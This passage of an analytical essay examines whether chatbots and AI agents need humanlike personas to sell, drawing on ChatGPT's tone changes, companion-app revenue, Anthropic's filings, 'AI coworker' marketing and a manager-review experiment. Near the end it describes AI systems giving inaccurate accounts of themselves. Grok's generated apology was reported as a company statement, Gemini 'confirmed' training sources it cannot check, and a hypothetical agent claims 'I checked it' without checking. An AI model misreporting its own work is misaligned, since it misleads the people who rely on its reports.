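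OpenAI's management nevertheless treated ChatGPT's new manner as a commercial problem. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

This closely resembles competitive need. OpenAI was worried about rivals, but it was aiming for a gain of a few percent in a product that hundreds of millions of people were already using in its colder form. Turley's explanation could also be wrong. If other companies' models had become more useful, ChatGPT could have lost ground to them whatever its personality.

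OpenAI's remedy was GPT-5.1, released on November 12, 2025, with a warmer, more conversational tone. VICE reported that it was also better at following instructions. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.1 kept answering in exactly six words as requested, whereas GPT-5 had stopped by its second reply. Either change could therefore explain any later rise in use. VICE's reviewer had liked the plainer GPT-5, was uneasy about the new friendliness, and was more excited about the better instruction following.

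OpenAI continued in the same direction by letting customers choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". On January 22, 2026, it also made the default manner of a later model, GPT-5.2, more conversational. Offering a choice makes sense when customers disagree, and counting how many people pick each style could produce useful evidence. But people who pick "friendly" may already be the most frequent users, so a higher return rate among them wouldn't prove that friendliness brought them back.

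A week after that update, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a second backlash, partly over the newer model's colder personality. This time OpenAI went ahead, but programmers could still use GPT-4o, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

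The 0.1 percent figure is weak evidence that few users valued warmth, because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* points out that only paying subscribers had the menu for selecting models. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. OpenAI had also made its newer models warmer by then, so people who wanted a friendly chatbot could get one without GPT-4o. The figure therefore mostly measures how many users wanted that particular model.

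With a product this size, even 0.1 percent of users probably meant hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI was willing to disappoint them, which suggests that it didn't consider their attachment essential to its business. But it seems not to have wanted to risk upsetting subscribers without warning, since it had earlier rushed to restore the model.

### What people use ChatGPT for

OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT suggests that most don't come to it for company. If they did, a persona would be close to essential there too. According to a summary from the United Nations University, 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, 0.4 percent involved games or role-play, and 4.2 percent concerned programming.

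OpenAI also sorted messages by what the user was trying to do. Eleven percent were "expressing", a category for messages that neither ask for information nor request a piece of work, and that usually involve reflection, exploration or play. This share is much larger than the 2.3 percent for relationships and role-play combined because the category covers more than companionship. On either measure, most messages sought information or practical help. About 70 percent of use was unrelated to work, but private use, such as asking for a dinner recipe, isn't necessarily companionship.

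Small shares of ChatGPT's use can still amount to many messages or people. Users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and 2.3 percent of that is about 58 million. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15 percent of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.2 million people.

A more humanlike voice doesn't seem to explain who has this kind of trouble. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes research in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied 4,076 users who shared their conversations and recruited another 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice mode made no difference to participants' mental and social outcomes. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes, though loneliness could lead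 to heavy use as well as result from it.

The message counts have a more basic limitation as evidence about sales. They record why people write, but a persona might keep people writing for other reasons. On Agnes, the commercial platform in the persona experiment, the warm version led more users to return with practical tasks. Topic labels can also hide personal conversations. Someone who asks how to tell a parent about a divorce wants advice and perhaps sympathy. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

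The usage study makes it unlikely that most ChatGPT users want a companion. It doesn't show how many users who want a recipe would mind getting it in the impersonal style of a cookbook.

### What companion apps earn

Companion apps can earn substantial revenue from relatively few users. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs both a companion app, Maoxiang, and a general chatbot, Doubao. *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites estimates by the app-data firm Sensor Tower for iPhone and iPad apps in China. In the first quarter of 2026, Doubao led AI apps in downloads and active users, but Maoxiang led in revenue. Maoxiang usually had 1 to 2 million monthly users, while Doubao had more than 200 million daily users.

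Maoxiang's owners charge users the way games and online novels do. A subscription costs 25 yuan a month (about $3.50), and users can also buy a virtual currency called "cat food" or further chapters of a story. The article attributes repeated payments to the time and emotion users have already invested, and mentions one who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months.

The comparison is somewhat skewed in Maoxiang's favor, because Doubao offers most of its service for free and faces many free rivals. Sensor Tower's ranking also covers only in-app purchases on Apple devices. Maoxiang has made a little over $22 million from these since March 2024, or roughly 160,000 yuan a day, while Doubao's daily revenue was below 1 million yuan, so Doubao may earn more overall. It is safer to conclude that Maoxiang, the companion app, earns far more per user.

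Character.AI, which had a larger audience, filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026 with about 12 million users. It was losing $8 to $9 million a month, according to a Reuters report cited in DoNews' *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？*, an article on the Chinese companion market. According to the Huxiu article, its subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million, apparently per month, while computing at one point cost $10 million a month.

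PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) links the bankruptcy to computing costs that rise with every conversation. As with the warm persona on Agnes, longer conversations don't necessarily bring in more money, and under a flat subscription the most devoted users cost the most to serve.

Other companion products closed in 2026 for various reasons. The game company miHoYo launched one about a young pianist named Olivia Lin and ended its online service after 29 days, though at one point 82 percent of its reviews were favourable. Another Chinese app, EVE, had to shut down temporarily just after its launch because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. These failures are evidence that a character people like doesn't guarantee a profit, but only weak evidence against the appeal of humanlike characters.

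### Coding tools and programming interfaces

Anthropic's accounts show much more money being spent on practical work. The company published them in the prospectus that American law requires before a firm sells shares to the public, and added third-quarter results in November 2026. Revenue for that quarter was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, Anthropic took in as much about every three hours as Maoxiang's entire reported total.

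Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from organisations that pay by use. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports $13.1 billion in revenue from usage charges in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion from subscriptions, which include plans for companies as well as individuals. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 customers were each worth more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier.

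Anthropic reached this position without a very large public following. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30 percent for ChatGPT and 21.8 percent for Gemini. Mass affection for the character therefore doesn't explain Claude's sales to businesses.

Claude Code, a coding agent, accounts for much of the growth. A programmer types a request, and the agent edits files, runs tests and tries to correct its mistakes. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Claude Code's annualized sales had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each user of Anthropic's main business plan who doesn't use it for coding.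 The heaviest-spending 5 percent, who use Claude Code, spend about twenty times as much. The typical gap must be smaller, because this compares the top of one group with the average of another.

Customers also spend more over time. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that a group of customers now spends about nine times as much in total as the same group did a year earlier. The figure can be this high even if some of those customers have left, as long as the others spend enough to make up for them.

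This kind of retention measures spending, so it isn't comparable with return visits to a companion app. A coding agent that works for an hour uses far more computing power than a short chat, and so costs the customer far more. Anthropic also leaves individual subscribers out of the calculation. The figure does show that organisations greatly expanded their use after trying the product, which suggests they didn't buy it for its charm.

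| Product | What customers mainly buy | Reported size | Humanlike presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maoxiang | A relationship or story | Over $22 million in Apple purchases since March 2024 | Characters are the product |
| Character.AI | Conversation with characters | About 12 million users at bankruptcy | Characters are the product |
| Claude subscriptions | Chat and work tools | $3.2 billion in half a year | Named assistant that uses "I" |
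| Claude, charged by use | Coding agents and models for other software | $13.1 billion in half a year | Ranges from a named agent to nothing the user can see |
| Claude Code | Programming work | Annual pace above $2.5 billion in February 2026 | Named agent, typed conversation |

Price also matters in this market. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although greater use more than made up for it. Anthropic also cites lower costs to investors as a reason to expect demand, saying that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with its predecessor.

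But the humanlike chatbot may still help sell the plain service. According to Wallstreetcn, Claude has spread largely through developers and other professionals who try it and then persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic records the cost of computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense. If a pleasant persona attracts those first users, some of what a bank later pays for the API might depend on it, even if the bank's customers never see the name Claude.

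### Need in each market

It is very plausible that companion apps need humanlike design to succeed commercially. Without its characters, Maoxiang would be a weaker version of Doubao, which people can already use for free. Sellers can still remove particular features, such as pleading with users not to leave, and the sales figures don't show how much money each feature brings in.

General chatbots may need some warmth to compete. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, made its successors warmer and worried about daily use. But its colder product kept an enormous audience during this time, and the early, stiff ChatGPT is further evidence that a general chatbot can sell without much warmth. This history helps show how friendly the persona must be, but both versions had a first-person assistant, so it doesn't test whether a chatbot needs a persona at all.

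Sales of language models without a persona are most likely to be found where the model is built into other software. A company that buys Claude through an API can put it behind an ordinary button. Anthropic's $13.1 billion in usage charges over six months shows how large the market for practical work is, but the figure combines these hidden models with coding agents and with chatbots that other firms have named. A breakdown by what the final user sees would be much more informative. If products with only buttons and forms brought in even a tenth of the total, that would be $1.3 billion from language models that needed no visible persona.

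Coding agents are harder to judge. Claude Code's customers can check whether the program runs, and they probably care more about that than about how the agent talks. Yet the agent has a person's name and converses in the first person, and Anthropic's prospectus places such agents in a generation of "virtual collaborators", after chatbots and copilots. Claude Code's success therefore doesn't show whether the persona helps, makes no difference, or is something programmers merely tolerate. Anthropic could find out by giving some customers the same agent under a technical label, with reports such as "3 tests failed" in place of "I found three failing tests", and comparing their spending with that of other customers over the following months.

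## Selling AI as a worker

Anthropic's talk of "virtual collaborators" is typical of how companies now sell AI agents. Since 2024, large and small vendors have described agents as coworkers, teammates or employees, and some give them names, job titles and places on the customer's organisation chart. This framing could help sales by making an unfamiliar product easier to understand. It could also lead buyers to compare the price with a salary, which is far higher than most software prices.

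### Coworkers for hire

Microsoft's *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before* announced ten agents in October 2024 for sales, customer service, finance and supply-chain departments. As an example of what customers had already gained from Copilot, it said Honeywell equated the benefits with adding 187 full-time employees. That figure comes from an internal survey that 611 of 5,000 Honeywell employees answered, so it doesn't show that Honeywell avoided hiring anyone. Microsoft gave the agents plain names, such as "Supplier Communications Agent", and told customers to think of agents as "the new apps". By 2025 it was using warmer terms. Plaza and Machlovi's *Agents in the Org Chart* quotes Microsoft's annual Work Trend Index on "digital colleagues" and the "agent boss" who directs them.

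OpenAI (2026) went further in February with Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents. Customers can use it to "hire AI coworkers", which go through onboarding, receive feedback and become "dependable teammates". Some of this is ordinary software administration under another name. For instance, an agent's "identity" comes with permissions that control which systems it can use, but ordinary software such as a backup program also needs permissions. In the same announcement, an executive at the insurer State Farm, an early customer, used the older vocabulary, saying that the partnership would give its insurance agents and employees "better tools".

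Smaller firms often give their agents a personality. The software company Qualified described its sales agent Piper as "bright, hard-working" and praised the way she "crushes her pipeline targets" (quoted in Gene Marks, *The world is not quite ready for digital workers*). Cognition sells Devin as a software engineer. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released tools between April and June 2026 for managing teams of agents, and advertised many of the agents as digital colleagues.

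Vendors don't have to describe agents as workers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space called it a capable "AI Engineer" and reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saw it as the automated research intern he had wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead lists tasks such as filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. Buyers can check whether the model does each of these tasks, but if they are told only that it is an "intern", they have to guess which parts of an intern's job it can do.

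The comparison with employees also leaves out responsibility. OpenAI assures people who use ChatGPT as an agent that "you're always in control", because the software asks permission before important actions and the user can stop it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which quotes this assurance, points out that it makes the user responsible. A customer who "hires" an agent remains responsible for all of its mistakes, while a human clerk would answer for at least some of their own.

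### "Stop Hiring Humans"

Artisan, a San Francisco start-up, advertised its AI agents as replacements for human staff. Its agent Ava finds potential customers and emails them, work that companies usually give to junior salespeople. IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* reports that Artisan launched the campaign in October 2024 and later extended it to New York. In London, according to BusinessCloud, the company advertised that Artisans (its name for its agents) don't work from home in Ibiza. Another slogan was "Artisans are excited to work 70+ hours a week".

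Most of these jokes depend on Ava not being human. An agent that never takes a holiday is attractive because, like a dishwasher, it doesn't need time off. The campaign made a very strong claim about Ava's role, but apart from words like "excited" it didn't suggest that Ava has a mind. Elsewhere, Artisan's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, humanised the product by telling BusinessCloud that Ava "is a sales representative" and calling the software "she".

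Carmichael-Jack (2026), in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, says the billboards cost $2 million and brought in billions of impressions and millions of dollars in annual recurring revenue. The campaign may have paid for itself. But Artisan had no comparison group, and Carmichael-Jack attributes the success to provocation, so an equally offensive slogan about "sales automation" might have attracted as many customers.

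In August 2026 Artisan retired the slogan and announced that it was hiring its first human sales representative, who would make phone calls while Ava did the rest. Carmichael-Jack now says the slogan was about tedious work such as mass emailing. He also says that in every deployment he has watched, the customer had more people in sales and marketing after a year, and that the largest customer uses Ava alongside more than 1,000 human representatives. If so, the billboards misdescribed the product, since customers were buying an addition to their staff. Growing companies may also be more likely to buy sales software, so Ava may have had little to do with the growth of their teams.

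### Lattice's three-day experiment

Lattice sells software to personnel departments. On July 9, 2024, its chief executive announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way* (Franklin, 2024) that the company would give "digital workers" employee records, with onboarding, goals, performance metrics and a manager. A picture of the product showed Piper on an organisation chart. Franklin reported that more than half of the personnel managers Lattice had asked were already planning to hire digital workers. Franklin also said she had to look up the word "anthropomorphism", and wondered whether it applied to asking if digital workers would share our values.

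Lattice dropped the plan three days later, after what Rogelberg (2024) describes as a surge of online pushback. The announcement came at a bad time, because Lattice had laid off 15 percent of its own staff (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). Lattice's customers were also an unusually difficult audience for the idea, because their job is to look after human employees.

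The retreat shows that presenting AI as an employee can embarrass a seller. It is poor evidence about agent sales, since Lattice wasn't selling Piper and its customers had little time to leave in three days. A company that uses an agent needs to record which systems the agent can open and who is responsible for it, but it can do that without an employee record.

### Why a vendor would rather charge for a clerk

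Suppose a firm employs ten invoice clerks at $50,000 a year each. A vendor that charges $30 a month for each clerk who uses its software earns $3,600 a year. If the vendor instead offers a product that does the work of two clerks, it can charge half their combined pay, or $50,000 a year. The firm still saves $50,000 a year if it no longer employs those two clerks, and the vendor earns almost fourteen times as much.

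| | Software for ten clerks | Product that does two clerks' work |
|---|---|---|
| How the vendor sets the price | $30 × 10 clerks × 12 months | Half of 2 × $50,000 |
| Vendor's yearly revenue | $3,600 | $50,000 |
| Wages the firm no longer pays | $0, unless the clerks' saved time lets it cut jobs | $100,000 |

The firm should pay no more than it saves in wages, after subtracting what it spends on checking the product's work and what it loses to mistakes that nobody catches:

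> highest price = wages saved − cost of checking − cost of missed errors

If one of the remaining clerks spends a quarter of the year checking invoices ($12,500) and missed errors cost another $7,500, the limit falls from $100,000 to $80,000. A persona doesn't affect this limit unless it changes the work or the checking, so a plain "invoice processor" that saves the same two salaries is worth as much as Nora.

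Competition can also push the price well below the limit. If a rival sells an equally good product for $20,000, the firm has no reason to pay $50,000, whatever either product is called. Kowatek's *AI company trolls San Francisco with billboards saying "stop hiring humans"* reports that Artisan advertised its agent as costing 96 percent less than a person in the same role. For a $50,000 job, that would be $2,000 a year, which is much closer to the price of a software subscription than to half a salary. Artisan used the salary as a comparison to make its price look low.

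A persona might still help a vendor charge more by making the comparison with wages seem natural, or by persuading a manager to pay from the staff budget. But the vendor of a plain product can make the same comparison by advertising "half the cost of two clerks". Anthropic's revenue shows that customers also spend heavily on agents priced by use, without any reference to a salary.

Buyers consider more than expected performance. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises an experiment by Colaiacovo and Koning with 199 start-up founders. Compared with pessimistic information, optimistic information about AI raised the founders' estimates of its performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to let it work alone by about 4. Founders with similar estimates still differed widely in how much they would delegate, perhaps because some worried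 more about blame or liked to keep control. A humanlike role could conceivably affect delegation too, but the experiment gave founders information about performance, not personas.

The higher price therefore seems to depend mainly on the work, but only a sales trial of the same product under both descriptions could show whether the persona adds anything.

### What managers do with an "AI employee"

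Companies that buy AI use this framing, as do vendors. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, researchers associated with the Boston Consulting Group's think tank, explain that business leaders hope it will make AI feel less foreign to staff, or will signal the company's ambitions to investors and customers. Several of these researchers tested the framing's effects with Emma Wiles of Boston University.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in personnel or finance. Thirty-one percent reported that their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 percent that their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports the second figure as 23 percent of firms, but it is a percentage of the managers surveyed. They came from a commercial panel of experts, and more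 than half worked at companies with over 1,000 employees. Some companies describe AI both as a teammate and as a tool. Among managers with agents on the chart, 51 percent said that their leaders call AI a teammate, and 76 percent said that their leaders call it a tool.

The paper illustrates an AI employee with an invoice agent named Heath Ledger, which is very similar to Nora. Heath Ledger has a job description and monthly performance reviews, but a human manager has to approve every payment.

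About a week after the survey, the researchers gave the managers five documents containing deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers checked budgets and personnel managers checked job descriptions. The researchers randomly chose what each manager would read about the author: that it was an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. They analysed 813 managers who completed the task and passed an attention check. (The paper dates the experiment to January 2025, but its registration, Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, gives January 2026.)

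The main measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which combines two percentages. Recall is the share of all errors that a manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The formula is:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which contain an error. Recall is 0.35, precision is 0.70 and F1 is 0.47. Missed errors and false alarms both lower F1.

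Across all managers, the AI employee framing made no significant difference to any main outcome. The average F1 score was 0.481 with the tool and 0.003 lower with ALEX-3. The study was large enough that a true drop of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. With either framing, managers were about equally likely to ask for another review and held themselves similarly responsible.

Results were different among managers whose organisations already listed agents on a chart:

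| Outcome in this subgroup | AI tool | Change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07, or about 16 percent |
| Errors caught | 37 percent | −7 percentage points |
| Requests for another review at a possible cost | 50 percent | +22 points, or 44 percent |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 51 percent | −9 points |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI | 19 percent | +8 points |

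Wiles and colleagues think the framing affects people only if they find it believable. A manager whose organization chart already includes an AI agent may treat ALEX-3's draft as somebody else's work, while other managers may dismiss the title as empty talk. In an interview for HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared the effect to naming a spreadsheet Steve and eventually believing that Steve made the mistake.

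But managers didn't treat ALEX-3 like a person either. In the same subgroup, those who thought a human had written the drafts did slightly better than those who thought a tool had. So the vendor's comparison with staff fails, because the customer's managers check an "AI employee's" work less carefully than a tool's or a human's.

This result needs some caution. If the subgroup made up 23 percent of the 813 managers, it had about 190 people, or about 60 for each description of the author. The evidence that this subgroup differed from other managers is fairly strong for accuracy and requests for review, but weaker for responsibility. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance, because the public part of the registration doesn't mention organisation charts and the full analysis plan is not public. Wiles and colleagues checked whether frequent AI use, firm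 size or working in technology could explain the pattern, but none of these factors reproduced it.

The descriptions differed in the AI's history as well as its label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool. Those in the other AI group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months ago and handled such documents regularly. Managers could reasonably check a new tool more closely than one in use for half a year. A cleaner experiment would give the AI the same history in both groups.

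The rise in requests for review is also not clearly bad, though Rogelberg quotes Kropp, a co-author, calling it passing the buck. Under the experiment's rules, managers earned a reward for requesting review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost one if they had caught more. Managers in this subgroup caught only 37 percent on average even with the tool, so many of them were right to ask. The paper's measure of whether requests matched performance also improved with ALEX-3 in this group. Another review still costs an employer money, but less than an unnoticed error in a budget might.

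### Why both 16 and 18 percent circulate

News reports give two figures for the loss of accuracy, 16 percent and 18 percent. The 16 percent is the fall in the F1 score, although it is described in the paper's abstract as a fall in "error catching". HRD reports the same figure from a retitled version of the paper published in July. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) instead write in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors. This probably refers to errors caught, since recall fell by 7.1 points from 37 percent, or about 19 percent. The small difference may come from a slightly different version of the analysis.

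The more serious mistake is to apply either figure to everyone. O'Donnell writes that "people" caught 18 percent fewer errors, and Korn Ferry writes that managers are 16 percent worse at spotting agents' mistakes. For the full group, the difference was almost zero. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, correctly gives the overall result first and then the result for the subgroup.

### The framing didn't make managers keener to buy

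The adoption results are the most direct evidence on whether AI needs this kind of marketing. Among managers who read about the tool, 89 percent wanted to adopt AI tools for their work. The share was 1.6 percentage points lower among those who read about ALEX-3, a difference that could easily be chance. Managers also chose between hiring more people and spending the same amount on improving the AI system. With the tool, 88 percent chose the AI system, and ALEX-3 changed that by only half a point. So the framing did not make managers more willing to adopt AI or to fund it instead of hiring.

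The framing did make managers more comfortable with AI employees. When the AI was presented as a tool, 58 percent were comfortable managing an AI employee, and presenting it as ALEX-3 raised this by 11 points. A vendor that judged its campaign by asking customers how they felt about AI employees would conclude that it was working, even though customers were no more inclined to adopt AI than before.

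Most participants were already keen, so the framing had little room to increase their enthusiasm, and it might do more among sceptics. The managers also weren't choosing between competing products with their own company's money, so a vendor could still win customers from a rival by offering Nora. But nearly nine in ten managers wanted AI tools without the AI employee framing, which would be surprising if that framing were essential to selling agents.

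Calling AI a teammate may also make staff more worried and less trusting. In the survey, managers whose leaders used the term were more optimistic about AI, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. Rogelberg reports 7 percent more worry and 10 percent less trust as effects found in the experiment. However, the March version of the paper reports these links only as correlations in the survey, and it reports no effect on job worries in the experiment. Leaders who talk about AI teammates may also be more eager to cut jobs, so their employees could have good reason to worry regardless of the term their leaders use.

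Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that companies should treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, because this makes an agent's contribution easier to understand and so improves adoption. This position is closer to that of Wiles and colleagues than it seems, because they also want clear standards for reviewing an agent's work and a named person who is responsible for it. A company can do all of that for a product called "invoice processor". The experiment is evidence against calling agents employees and placing them on the organisation chart, but it doesn't count against managing them carefully.

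### The Turing trap and the demand for finished work

In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected to building machines that match human abilities as closely as possible. The name comes from the Turing test, which rewards such imitation. Brynjolfsson argued that when a machine can do a worker's job, the worker loses bargaining power over pay. As wealth and political influence move to whoever controls the machines, workers also lose the means to change this outcome, which is why he called it a trap. If a machine instead helps people do things they couldn't do before, employers still need those people, and they can claim a share of the gains.

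Brynjolfsson also thought that imitating humans allows only limited progress. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job they had, they would have had plenty of pottery but still no vaccines. He accepted that some automation is useful, but argued that engineers, managers and governments have too strong an incentive to automate. The United States, for example, taxes wages more heavily than capital.

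Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, similarly told O'Donnell that marketing agents as replacements for humans is "a losing proposition" and that developers should design them to improve human capabilities. O'Donnell also describes a Stanford project that asked 1,500 workers in 104 jobs what help they wanted. Law clerks wanted software to monitor progress across cases. But workers often did not want to automate the tasks that experts considered most suitable, such as sales representatives' checks of customers' credit ratings.

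A buyer could reply that a firm wants its invoices processed, not a more capable clerk. Maes made a similar point in 1997 about repairing her car. Workers may also understandably reject automation to keep their jobs, but that gives their employer no reason to refuse a cheaper service. A small business that could never afford a clerk doesn't replace anyone by buying an agent.

This is a good reply to the claim that replacement won't sell, and the example of the ten clerks shows why a vendor would want to sell it. It doesn't resolve Brynjolfsson's worry about who receives the gains, because a purchase can make sense for each firm and still leave workers as a group with less power. It also doesn't show that the product needs a persona. People buy dishwashers for clean dishes, and manufacturers don't need to give the machine a human name or job title to sell it.

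Replacing workers with AI and marketing AI as an employee are therefore separate choices. A button that extracts every field from an invoice could eliminate a clerk's job without seeming human at all. One company apparently uses Ava alongside more than 1,000 human salespeople, despite the aggressive slogan under which Ava is sold. Acemoglu's objection applies to both the product and its advertising, so calling ALEX-3 a tool would address only the advertising.

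### Whether agents do a worker's job

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested the claim that AI can fill a worker's role. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

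A product that gets 82 percent of the way may still be worth a lot of money, because a person can finish the job faster than starting from scratch. But that makes it a very good tool for an employee, whom the employer still needs. The models also rated their own output above better human work, so a company that lets agents review other agents may not notice what is missing.

Research is open-ended, and agents do better at narrower work. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reports that ServiceNow's "Autonomous Workforce" resolves more than 90 percent of the company's own first-level IT problems without human help. The figure is ServiceNow's own, but buyers can check this kind of figure. Despite the product's name, this is a claim about capability, since it is based on the share of requests resolved. If those requests made up most of a help-desk job, the claim that the product fills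 a worker's role would also be largely true.

Studies of employment in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI is replacing workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in a paper from August, found no widespread displacement, but employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. These findings fit a modest effect on people starting their careers much better than a general replacement of staff.

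These findings also concern AI rather than its marketing. A firm that hires fewer junior clerks affects the figures in the same way whether it bought Nora or a "Summarise" button. The ALEX-3 experiment comes closer to separating the two, because it changed only the description of the software. If calling software an employee led managers to replace people, some should have moved money from hiring to AI. There was no sign that they did, although most already preferred to spend it on AI.

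## Whether humanlike descriptions of language models are accurate

Whether a humanlike description is true doesn't depend on how well it works as marketing. A description misleads buyers if it is false, or if it is true but leads them to a false conclusion. "Our agent reads your invoices" may be true of a tool that extracts every field correctly, but a buyer might wrongly conclude that the tool would also notice a forged letterhead. As with Nora the clerk, claims about capability and claims about mind need separate tests.

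### Strong results and odd failures

AI systems can do some work that very few people can do. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof, which pairs a language model with methods from the game-playing program AlphaZero, had solved the sixth problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Only five contestants fully solved it. AI systems have since proved new results in research mathematics. Companies also spend heavily on coding agents such as Claude Code, which edit programs and test the results. In Epoch AI's tests of November 2026, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

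"Proves theorems" and "writes code" therefore accurately describe what these systems do. But a person who could do such work could also say which books they had read, and a chatbot answers that question much less reliably.

In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of training Gemini on copyrighted books. Gemini had produced details and quotations from N.K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season* and then, according to the complaint, "confirmed" that they came from its training material. A human author's admission of this kind would be strong evidence, but Gemini can't search its training data for the novel because developers don't keep that data inside the model.

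Gemini's reply may still be true, but the quotations are much better evidence because a model could also say "yes" about a book that was never in its training data. Asking about a few invented titles would help show how reliable the answer is. One of the law firms told Ball's publication that the complaint didn't rely on Gemini's reply, since it also included long passages that Gemini had reproduced word for word.

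Journalists made a similar mistake in January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and girls. Several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised or that xAI was fixing its safeguards. Their source was a post that Grok had generated when a user asked for a "heartfelt apology". xAI had issued no such statement. Grok also had no means of investigating what went wrong, whereas readers of a human apology can usually assume that somebody knows what happened.

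A business could make the same mistake by trusting an invoice agent that says "I checked it." A clerk who says this normally remembers checking, but an agent can generate the sentence whether or not it ran the check.

### The case against mental words

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article by the linguist Emily Bender, explains why people make such mistakes so easily. Bender argues that readers go beyond the words to work out what the author must have been trying to convey, based on what the author knows and expects them to know. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text. They do the same with a chatbot's output, although in Bender's view the chatbot only manipulates the forms of words. For example, a customer who reads "Your refund is on its way" will imagine that somebody approved it.

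This explains why people would perceive a mind in a chatbot even if it had none. It doesn't establish that a chatbot has no mind, because readers go through the same process with human authors, who do have minds. Bender's conclusion also requires that language models only manipulate word forms, which many philosophers dispute.

Bender suggests that apparent "reasoning" may likewise be something people read into the output. That is hard to maintain for AlphaProof's olympiad solutions, since it wrote them in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, without relying on anyone's interpretation. The check supports the claim about capability, but it provides no evidence that the system experienced anything while producing the proof.

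Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Cracks in a pavement that happened to spell STOP wouldn't be an order, even if people could read them. On this view, a chatbot can't lie, because it doesn't assert anything.

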